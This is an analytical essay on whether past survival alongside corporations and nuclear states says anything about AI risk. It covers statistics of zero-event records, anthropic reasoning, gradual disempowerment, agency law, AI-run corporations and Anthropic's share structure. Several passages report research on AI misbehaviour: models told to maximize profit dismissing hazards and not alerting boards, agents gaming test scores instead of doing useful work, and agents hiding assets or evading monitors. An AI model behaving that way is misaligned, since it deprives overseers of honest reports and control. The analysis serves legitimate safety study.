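Survival so far lowers the total probability of the two dangerous theories from 67 percent to 51 percent, but it is evidence almost entirely against the crudest theory. Even if that theory had made survival impossible, the total would have fallen only to 50 percent. The history of companies does not help in choosing between the other two theories, because no company has ever been able to overpower all opposition.

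### What it means to have survived

People who say that humans survived corporations may be talking about the species, the people directly affected, human control or human welfare. The species survived, but for most of the history of companies and states, none of them, including the Dutch East India Company, could have exterminated it even if their leaders had wanted to.

Many of the people directly affected did not survive, including most of the Bandanese who did not escape the conquest of their islands and millions of peasants in Bengal and China. Their experience is arguably closer to what people fear from AI than that of shareholders in Amsterdam. They could not restrain a stronger agent, and outside help came late or never. If an AI system became more powerful than all of humanity, there would be no outsiders to help.

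Human control of organisations survived in the sense that some people were always in charge, even when those they governed had no say. A farmer in Bengal in 1770, for example, had lost control of his future to other human beings. Control by some human is almost guaranteed by definition as long as organisations consist of people, so its survival is poor evidence that people would keep control of something that isn't made of people.

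Human welfare has mostly improved, but welfare can rise while people lose control, and the rise may not last. An office worker with a hospital nearby is better off than a Stone Age hunter, though the hunter had more influence over the decisions of his small band. A food company that pursues sales might begin by selling fresher food, which benefits customers. Once it has used up the easy improvements, it might sell more by making snacks that people find hard to stop eating. Its goal is still sales, but more effort toward it now harms customers.

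Only the survival of the species and of human control is relevant to the risk of an existential catastrophe, but much of the comfort people take from living with corporations comes from how well off people are.

### What 77 years without a nuclear war can show

Nuclear-armed states provide a better test, because they can destroy much of the world. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have not fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. How reassuring this is depends on what one can infer from the absence of such a war so far.

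Surgeons have the same difficulty when an operation has gone well every time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a record without complications doesn't mean a risk of zero. Suppose the risk in each trial is *p* and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. It reaches 5 percent when

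*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this figure the 95 percent upper bound because a higher risk would have produced such a clean record less than one time in twenty. The approximation is good when *n* is above about 30.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to make a single estimate. If every possible risk from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely at the start, then after *n* trials without a disaster, the chance of one in the next trial is

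1 / (*n* + 2)

Treating each of the 77 years as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a risk of 1/79, or about 1.3 percent, for the next year. The upper bound is 3/77, or about 3.9 percent. If the risk stayed at that bound for a century, the chance of a nuclear war would be

1 − (1 − 0.039)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

So by a common statistical standard, 77 years of peace are compatible with a risk of disaster over the next hundred years anywhere from close to zero to near certainty. The upper end of this range shouldn't be read as an estimate of how likely disaster is.

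A short record can be strong evidence against a large risk, but it does little to distinguish between small ones. The chance of 77 clean years would have been about 1 in 3,000 if the annual risk had been 10 percent, 46 percent if it had been 1 percent, and 93 percent if it had been 0.1 percent. The record therefore favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only two to one. Yet over a century, the chance of war is about 10 percent at the lower of these two risks and about 63 percent at the higher.

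The starting assumption also has a large effect. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up better on scans. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has had a reaction. Based on those patients alone, the upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's risk. If the calculation instead starts from the assumption that the new agent is probably about as safe as the old one, the estimated risk for the next patient is about 0.02 percent.

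The same method gives very different answers about nuclear war:

| Assumption before looking at the 77 years | Estimated risk next year | Estimated risk over the next century |
|---|---|---|
| Every annual risk is equally likely | 1.3% | 56% |
| Risks near 0 and 100 percent are more likely than those in between | 0.6% | 34% |
| The annual risk is about 0.1 percent, a belief as firm as if it came from 1,000 earlier years | 0.09% | 9% |

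Statisticians have used both of the first two assumptions to represent ignorance, yet one gives about twice the annual risk of the other. The estimate from the third barely changes with the record, because 77 years are few compared with 1,000. A constant annual risk of 1.3 percent would add up to 72 percent over a hundred years. The 56 percent figure is lower because each further year of peace would be a reason to lower the estimate of annual risk.

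Using the upper bound to be cautious can backfire. Casey, a daughter of one of these researchers, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the doctors had used the upper bound for the false-alarm rate, they would have estimated Casey's chance of being ill at under 2 percent. Winkler and colleagues used their best estimate of the rate and got about 5 percent. Similarly, a government that assumed a 3.9 percent annual risk of nuclear war might think it prudent to hand its early-warning system to a poorly tested AI.

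Even the choice of *n* is debatable. The rules treat all years alike, but 1962 was far more dangerous than 1995, and leaders learned from one crisis before they faced the next. A count of zero also leaves out the near-launches, which are evidence that the risk was not negligible.

### Counting small firms

Counting individual companies gives a reassuring but misleading bound on the risk. If 100 million firms have existed and none has destroyed humanity, the upper bound is 3 in 100 million per firm. But nearly all of those firms were businesses like bakeries, which could not have destroyed humanity whatever their goals were, so their failure to do so is no evidence about agents that could.

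Suppose that only ten of the 100 million firms ever had enough power to be a real test. Then only those ten count, so *n* is ten and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 percent.

The trials must also be independent. Companies in the same country share courts, police and a currency, so the good behavior of a thousand companies may be evidence only that their government is effective. If that government collapsed, they might all start behaving differently at once. Copies of an AI model have even more in common, so a million copies that have worked without incident may amount to little more than one test of the model under the conditions it has encountered so far.

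For the repaired case about AI, the relevant trials would be agents able to overpower all of humanity, and there have been none. With *n* at zero, Laplace's rule just gives back its starting assumption, a chance of one half, and the upper bound is 100 percent. Any lower estimate of the danger has to come from evidence about how AI systems work and what restrains them, or from a convincing reason to treat weaker agents as a guide to stronger ones.

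### Whether a disaster could have appeared in the record

If a company had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. This is an observer selection effect, in which the fact that observers exist limits what evidence they can find. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this effect leads people to underestimate how often events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions happen, because people can only make the estimate on a planet where people survived.

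In their example, each period of history has a 1 in 2 chance of an enormous eruption, and life survives only 1 in 10 of these eruptions. People who look back must have survived every period. The chance that a period they survived contained an eruption is

(1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/10) = 1/11

Survivors therefore find eruptions in about one period in 11, when the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

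Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that survivors should still treat the observed eruption rate as a good estimate of the true rate. They know not only how many eruptions there were but also that life has lasted this long, which would be very unlikely if eruptions were common.

Suppose that life has lasted 11 periods with one eruption, and compare a true eruption rate of 1/2 per period with one of 1/11. Life is about 280 times as likely to last that long at the lower rate. If it does last, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues emphasise. Together, these figures favour the lower rate by roughly 70 to 1. Someone who considers only the factor of four is neglecting the base rate, like a doctor who trusts a positive test without considering how rare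 the disease is.

Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill could have seen Earth's volcanoes kill everyone, but she sees that they didn't and reasonably concludes that eruptions that deadly are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same geological evidence, but he could not have lived to see everyone killed. Thomas argues that this gives Jack no reason to disagree with Jill, because beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, whether or not they could have had different evidence.

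The same dispute affects estimates of natural extinction risk. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000 each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) raises the concern that a species might need a long time to develop science, so any species able to study its own past would find a long history even if its risk of extinction had been high. The paper uses models to account for this. Thomas argues that no correction is necessary, because humans could have died out during that long wait and didn't. The estimate covers only natural dangers, so it provides no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons or AI.

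Toby Crisford argued against the anthropic shadow earlier, in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), though he described himself as extremely uncertain. The matter isn't entirely settled. Thomas assumes that chances can be treated in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist, and expects some philosophers to object. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) explains that we must choose a population of observers and count ourselves as typical of it before we can infer anything from our own existence. If there are very many inhabited planets, some will survive however dangerous planets are, and a few unusual choices of population bring the shadow back. Thomas's position seems better supported, since it gives Jack and Jill the same answer without any such choice.

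The effect matters less for companies and states than for asteroids. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could record it. People who had permanently lost control of their future to an artificial agent would also still be alive, and they would notice the loss unless they had come to think of it as normal.

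## Whether the human dependence that restrained institutions extends to AI

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about agents strong enough to overpower everyone. The reasons weaker agents stayed within limits may be more informative. One hypothesis is that companies and states stayed within limits because they depended on people. Any soldier, clerk, taxpayer or lender can stop cooperating, so an institution that needs them has to keep enough of them willing to continue.

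Germany provided a clear example in March 1920, when rebel troops seized Berlin and declared a nationalist politician, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. The elected government fled, and trade unions and Social Democrats called a general strike. Workers stopped the trains and cut off much of the city's power, senior officials refused to take Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not release money to him. He gave up after four days, although no army had defeated his troops.

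Being needed does not always protect people. Leopold's companies needed villagers to gather rubber, and took hostages to make them do it. The Hudson's Bay Company needed Cree hunters just as badly but could not force them, so it traded with them. Dependence therefore restrains an institution only when people can withhold what it needs. Even then they may not do so, as in 1959, when most Chinese officials went on collecting grain from starving villages.

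AI could end this dependence in two ways. An institution could replace its people with AI systems that obey orders, or an AI system could pursue an outcome of its own and need few people from the start.

### Five kinds of leverage

| Restraint | Whether it holds for AI now | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can refuse orders or leak secrets | Partly, since people still run AI companies and data centres | Automating jobs in which refusal matters, such as policing and auditing |
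| Workers and taxpayers can withhold labour and money | Mostly | AI that does most paid work and provides most tax revenue |
| Lenders and legislatures can cut off support | Yes, for companies that build AI | Profits large enough to replace loans, or governments that cannot manage without AI |
| Courts can punish individuals | Yes for developers and users, no for the software | Agents that nobody can trace to a person |
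| Decisions move at human speed | No, for a growing share of work | Software has already removed much of it |

Refusal works partly because people differ. If an officer orders a hundred soldiers to fire on a crowd, a few may refuse, and others may follow their example. A hundred copies of one AI model are likely to respond alike. Developers train models to refuse some requests, so a model might refuse an order that most soldiers would obey. But whoever controls the model can usually train the refusals out of every copy.

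Leaks depend on individuals too. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents, which is how the public learned of its lawyer's private remark that nicotine was addictive. Law firms now use software for much of this kind of document review, and software will report a scandal to outsiders only if someone has designed or trained it to, or if it has learned to by accident during training.

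Funders probably have the firmest hold on AI systems at present. Parliament could impose terms on the East India Company because the Company depended on its charter and on credit, and an AI system depends at least as much on computers that somebody owns and electricity that somebody pays for. This hold would weaken if a system could earn its own money, or copy itself to machines without their owners noticing. Copying also limits what courts can do, because ordering a company to delete a model achieves little if thousands of strangers have already downloaded it.

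Institutions worked at human speed, which gave everyone else time to react, but AI agents that finish in days what would take a research department years don't allow that time. People can partly make up for this by writing rules in advance for machines to apply, as the Chicago exchange did with its five-second trading pause, but they have to foresee what will go wrong.

### Gradual disempowerment

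Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a detailed account of what might happen if institutions stopped needing people. They do not assume that any AI system seizes power, or even that one disobeys. By "alignment" they mean how well a system gives people what they want, and they apply the word to economies, states and cultures as well as to software. Their argument has six steps:

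1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing about them guarantees this.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. AI that replaces this labour and thought weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
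5. Misalignment spreads from one system to another, since money buys political influence and political influence can make money.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Wages and other payments for labour make up around 60 percent of American output, and consumer spending around 70 percent. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want an income, and because the buyer earns one too. If AI did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. The change could begin before AI is good enough to do a job, because people stop training for work they expect to lose.

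States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed rulers to extend schooling and political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. AI could raise revenue, watch the population and carry out orders without forming a rival faction or objecting out of conscience, which is part of its appeal to governments.

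Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. A harmful ideology has so far needed living people to spread it, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could sustain such an ideology without people. The paper gives Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as a small and mostly harmless precedent. People posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

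People might notice all this and still not stop it, because a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human officers fears losing a war. The result may not look like a disaster at first. In relative disempowerment, people are richer than ever but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

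### Objections to the argument

Voters could tax AI and share out the money. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) suggest roughly this in *How to Count AIs*, pointing out that people will still be able to elect representatives, keep AI out of critical sectors and redistribute its profits. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the burden onto the state. Citizens who live on government payments no longer support the government with their taxes, so it gains leverage over them when they most need it to listen.

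Countries that depend on oil revenue provide some evidence about this. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments live on rents from a resource and need few taxes from citizens. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined a much longer period and found no such effect. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears only from about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies.

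Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969, and has remained one. Many democracies also support pensioners whose labour they no longer need. So a government does not necessarily abandon people once it can manage without their work. But in these countries people still staff the police, courts and army, and pensioners benefit from the votes of workers who expect to grow old. The evidence gives some support to the claim that dependence on people restrains institutions, and rather less to the claim that nothing else can do so.

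Another objection is that AI systems that do what their users want would help those users protect themselves. A citizen could ask one which new law would reduce her influence and how to oppose it. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control without realising it. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would lose control through competition, because each company may understand the danger and still gain by replacing its staff before its rivals do. Carbon emissions have likewise continued for decades after people understood the harm. AI might also make agreements much easier to negotiate and enforce, but nobody knows whether this would outweigh the competitive pressure.

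*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this kind of scenario, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that the scenarios all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But losing jobs and influence gives people a motive to interrupt the advance, and for some time they would still have the means. Strikes and elections work best early on, before AI has replaced workers. A slow decline therefore leaves more chances to resist than a sudden takeover would, although each may seem like the wrong time to act.

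Runciman reaches a similar worry through a different argument. States and corporations have so far had to rely on people to think for them, but with AI they could use machines instead. He is less afraid of a robot that rebels than of a state or company that keeps its old powers but no longer has many people in it. Kulveit and colleagues give a further reason to expect this outcome, since competition rewards the institutions that replace people first.

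### Telling a model to maximize profit

If AI takes over the jobs in which employees notice trouble, a good deal depends on whether it reports the trouble. Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, tested this on eight language models from eight companies:

- OpenAI's o4-mini
- xAI's Grok 3 Mini
- DeepSeek-R1
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash
- Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5
- Alibaba's Qwen3-235B
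- Baidu's ERNIE 4.5
- ByteDance's Seed 1.6

Each model acted as a financial assistant at a fictional cleaning products company. It read one document, rated any problem it found, and indicated whether the board should be told.

Every document combined a borderline warning with an expert's reassurance. In the first, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that four was still below the board's threshold of five. In the second, one shift had several times as many near-misses as the others, which a manager attributed to that shift's good reporting habits. In the third, a bathroom cleaner's eye-irritation score fell on the boundary for a stricter warning label.

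In a third of the trials, the model had no stated objective. In another third, its instructions included a short paragraph that made maximizing the company's profitability its primary objective and warned against both needless alarms and missed risks. The remaining trials used a version that specified what each kind of mistake would cost. With 50 repetitions of every combination, there were 3 × 3 × 8 × 50 = 3,600 trials. A panel of three AI models judged whether each answer had accepted the expert's reassurance. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the eight models tested.

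The shorter profit paragraph made answers that dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more common. It had a larger effect on what reached the board:

| Behaviour | No objective | Profit objective |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% |
| Cited profit as a reason to raise the alarm | 56.0% | 46.1% |
| Cited profit as a reason to dismiss the concern | 24.2% | 36.1% |

The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99 percent of their written reasoning, with or without the profit objective. Spelling out the consequences of both mistakes reduced the objective's effect on reports to the board but did not remove it, as 66.0 percent of the resulting answers recommended telling the board.

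A further experiment with four models tested the objective alone by leaving out the warnings about needless alarms. An instruction to maximize profit still raised the rate of dismissive answers by 8.3 points. Instructions to maximize growth or efficiency each raised it by 9.7 points. An equally forceful instruction about safety had almost no effect.

The effect on dismissive answers varied widely between models. In the main experiment, it was 20.7 points for o4-mini and about zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and Qwen. In a small follow-up, the effect for o4-mini fell to about 3 points when the model reasoned for longer. This suggests that developers can avoid the problem, at least in simple cases. The variation also means that the averages depend heavily on which models the experiment included. One of the five statistical analyses, which accounted for the sample having only eight models,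 fell just short of the usual standard of significance.

There are other reasons for caution. A competent reviewer could reasonably have dismissed these warnings, so a model that dismissed them was not necessarily wrong, and the models always reported unmistakable hazards. Each trial used a single document about an invented company, and stronger models have since replaced most of those tested. An instruction to use "sound business judgment" had an effect of 7.2 points, close to that of the bare profit instruction, so any businesslike instruction may produce the effect, not just one about profit.

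The main gap in the comparison with companies is that no human employees did the same task. People whose bonuses depend on profit also explain away bad news, and they may do so more often than o4-mini. But a manager who wants a human workforce to keep quiet has to influence many people, some of whom will talk. With software, one paragraph of instructions can influence every copy that reads it, and whoever wrote it may not have intended to keep anything quiet.

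### Agency law

Several proposals would apply the restraints on employees and companies directly to AI agents. Kolt starts from agency law, which governs one person acting for another. Under it, for example, agents may generally appoint a helper only if the person they represent has agreed or an emergency makes it impossible to ask. An AI agent can start dozens of helpers in a moment, so a user would have to decide beforehand whether to allow this.

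Bonuses and fines are harder to apply to AI, because they work on people who want money. Developers could train an AI agent to value its own money, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that many AI failures come from incompetence rather than disloyalty. For example, fining an agent that misunderstood a refund policy would not help it understand the policy.

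Kolt's own approach relies more on making agents visible and holding someone liable for them. AI agents are in some ways easier to watch than employees, because they can log everything they do, developers can read their intermediate reasoning, and researchers can run experiments on them that could not be run on employees. Kolt also wants agents to take account of people other than their users, which is close to what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment.

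The approach assumes that someone can work out from the records what an agent did, and do so in time to matter. The main objection is that agents may produce far more records than people can read. Kolt discusses using other AI agents as monitors, but warns that they are subject to the same risks and that people may trust them too much. A copy of the agent would be an especially weak monitor. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its decision.

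### Companies that AI would run

Arbel and colleagues think that holding people liable will not be enough, because owners often cannot predict or supervise what their AI agents do. In their hypothetical example, set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents, and one of the agents involved connects the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and none of the others admits to the decision.

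One proposed remedy is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, and its managing agent could give helpers narrow permissions, such as spending up to $100. Anything an agent did under the certificate would count as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp would pay for any damage, so a court would not need to decide how many agents there were or which one was to blame.

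The managing agent would then have a reason to choose its helpers carefully, since a bad one could waste or forfeit the money. A-corps that chose badly would go broke, and those that survived would tend to pursue consistent goals. A simplified version of the incentive is that an A-corp will avoid a harmful act as long as

gain from the act < chance of losing its assets × value of those assets

Both sides measure how much the A-corp can advance its goal, whatever that is. The proposal therefore assumes that AI agents have lasting goals, need resources to achieve them, and expect that the law can take those resources away. Instrumental convergence is useful here, because a court can threaten to take money and computing power from an agent that wants them.

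It also makes the proposal risky. Once an agent was strong enough to hide or defend its assets, it would have almost no chance of losing them, so the threat of taking them away would have little effect. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would at least hold their wealth where the state can see it. They add that lawful trade would give agents something to lose by rebelling, and that other A-corps that profit from the legal order would help defend it.

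These replies are convincing as long as each A-corp is much weaker than the state, but less so if many A-corps run the same few models, which might all turn against people at the same time. An A-corp with little money also has little to lose, like a shareholder with limited liability. Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability at first, partly to encourage people to use the system, and would make owners pay more if experience showed this was necessary.

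An A-corp would also have the legal form of a company but lack most of the people who have restrained companies from inside. It would have an owner, but no paralegal who might secretly copy documents. Courts would have to provide some of the restraint that employees used to provide.

### Discipline through prices

Prices might restrain AI agents without any court. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, builds a mathematical model of this. A firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent can do useful work with it or divert it to raising a score that its owner does not care about, for instance by passing a software test without writing software that works. The agent values both the firm's profit and the score, so it chooses the diverted amount *b* to maximize

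*m* × profit(*A* − *b*) + score(*b*)

Here *A* is the total capacity and *m* is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep after allowing for disasters.

Suppose agents throughout the economy divert more capacity. Employees have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer of them and wages fall. Lower wages make useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which gives agents a reason to go back to it. But diversion also makes an economy-wide loss more likely. If *q* is the chance of that loss and *ρ* is the share of output that survives it,

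*m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq*

An example with invented figures shows how this weakens the discipline. Suppose one more unit of useful work adds 10 to profit, one more unit of diversion adds 8 to the score, and half of output would survive a loss. If the chance of a loss is 10 percent, *m* is 0.95 and the agent values the useful work at 9.5, so it does the work. If the chance is 60 percent, *m* is 0.7 and the useful work is worth only 7 to the agent, so it diverts the capacity. Diversion is worth 8 in both cases, because an agent that has passed its test gets the credit whatever happens to the firm later.

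More diversion therefore raises the shared risk, which makes diversion more attractive. The same economy can settle at a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI systems for plausible figures to put into the model. Their central estimates, which are educated guesses by the kind of system in question rather than measurements, implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion.

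In the model, closer checking of agents does not always help. If every firm checks more closely, wages rise again and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the benefit. Firms do better if they all move a little spending from computing capacity to checking, but no firm has enough reason to do this alone, because most of the reduction in shared risk would benefit others. This is an externality, like pollution, and someone has to deal with it.

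Price discipline requires an agent that cares about its firm's profit. An agent that cared only about its score would ignore prices, and the late o3 checkpoint's attention to its grader suggests that this possibility is not merely theoretical. The wage effect also depends on firms needing people to work alongside AI. If AI replaced those workers, there would be no wages left to fall, so this part of the discipline would disappear, as would the workers' own leverage.

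### Anthropic's shareholders, founders and trustees

Because companies own the most advanced AI systems, restraints on those companies still restrain AI. The AI company Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and the filing sets out who will be able to overrule its leaders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock, of which these four matter most here:

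| Class | Who holds it | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | At most 49.9% of the vote, however many shares exist |
| F | One share, held through a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

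The filing warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect any vote. Each founder has promised to give away 80 percent of their stock, but this would not reduce their control, because the Class F share carries votes and no claim on profits. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, who used to run the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

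Friedman expected shareholders to dismiss executives who spent shareholders' money on good causes. Anthropic has largely removed that threat, so its leaders could give up profit for safety and keep their jobs, but the same arrangement would protect them if they did the reverse. Public shareholders could not stop them, so any restraint would have to come from the trust, employees, customers, suppliers or governments.

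The trust may be less independent than its share suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Because the founders need their support to overrule the trust, employees have unusual formal leverage as well as the ordinary power to resign. Those who own stock also have a financial reason to favour growth.

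Funders' leverage is hard to judge. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so no lender can dictate terms as the British government did to the East India Company in 1773. But Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions. With bills that large, the company needs customers and suppliers, who may have more practical influence than shareholders who lack the votes to win.

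Share classes do not reduce pressure from competitors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will not slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Kulveit and colleagues predict this kind of pressure, which would exist even if Anthropic had no outside shareholders. The structure would face a real test if the directors chosen by the trust wanted to hold back a profitable model that the founders and most of the staff wanted to release.
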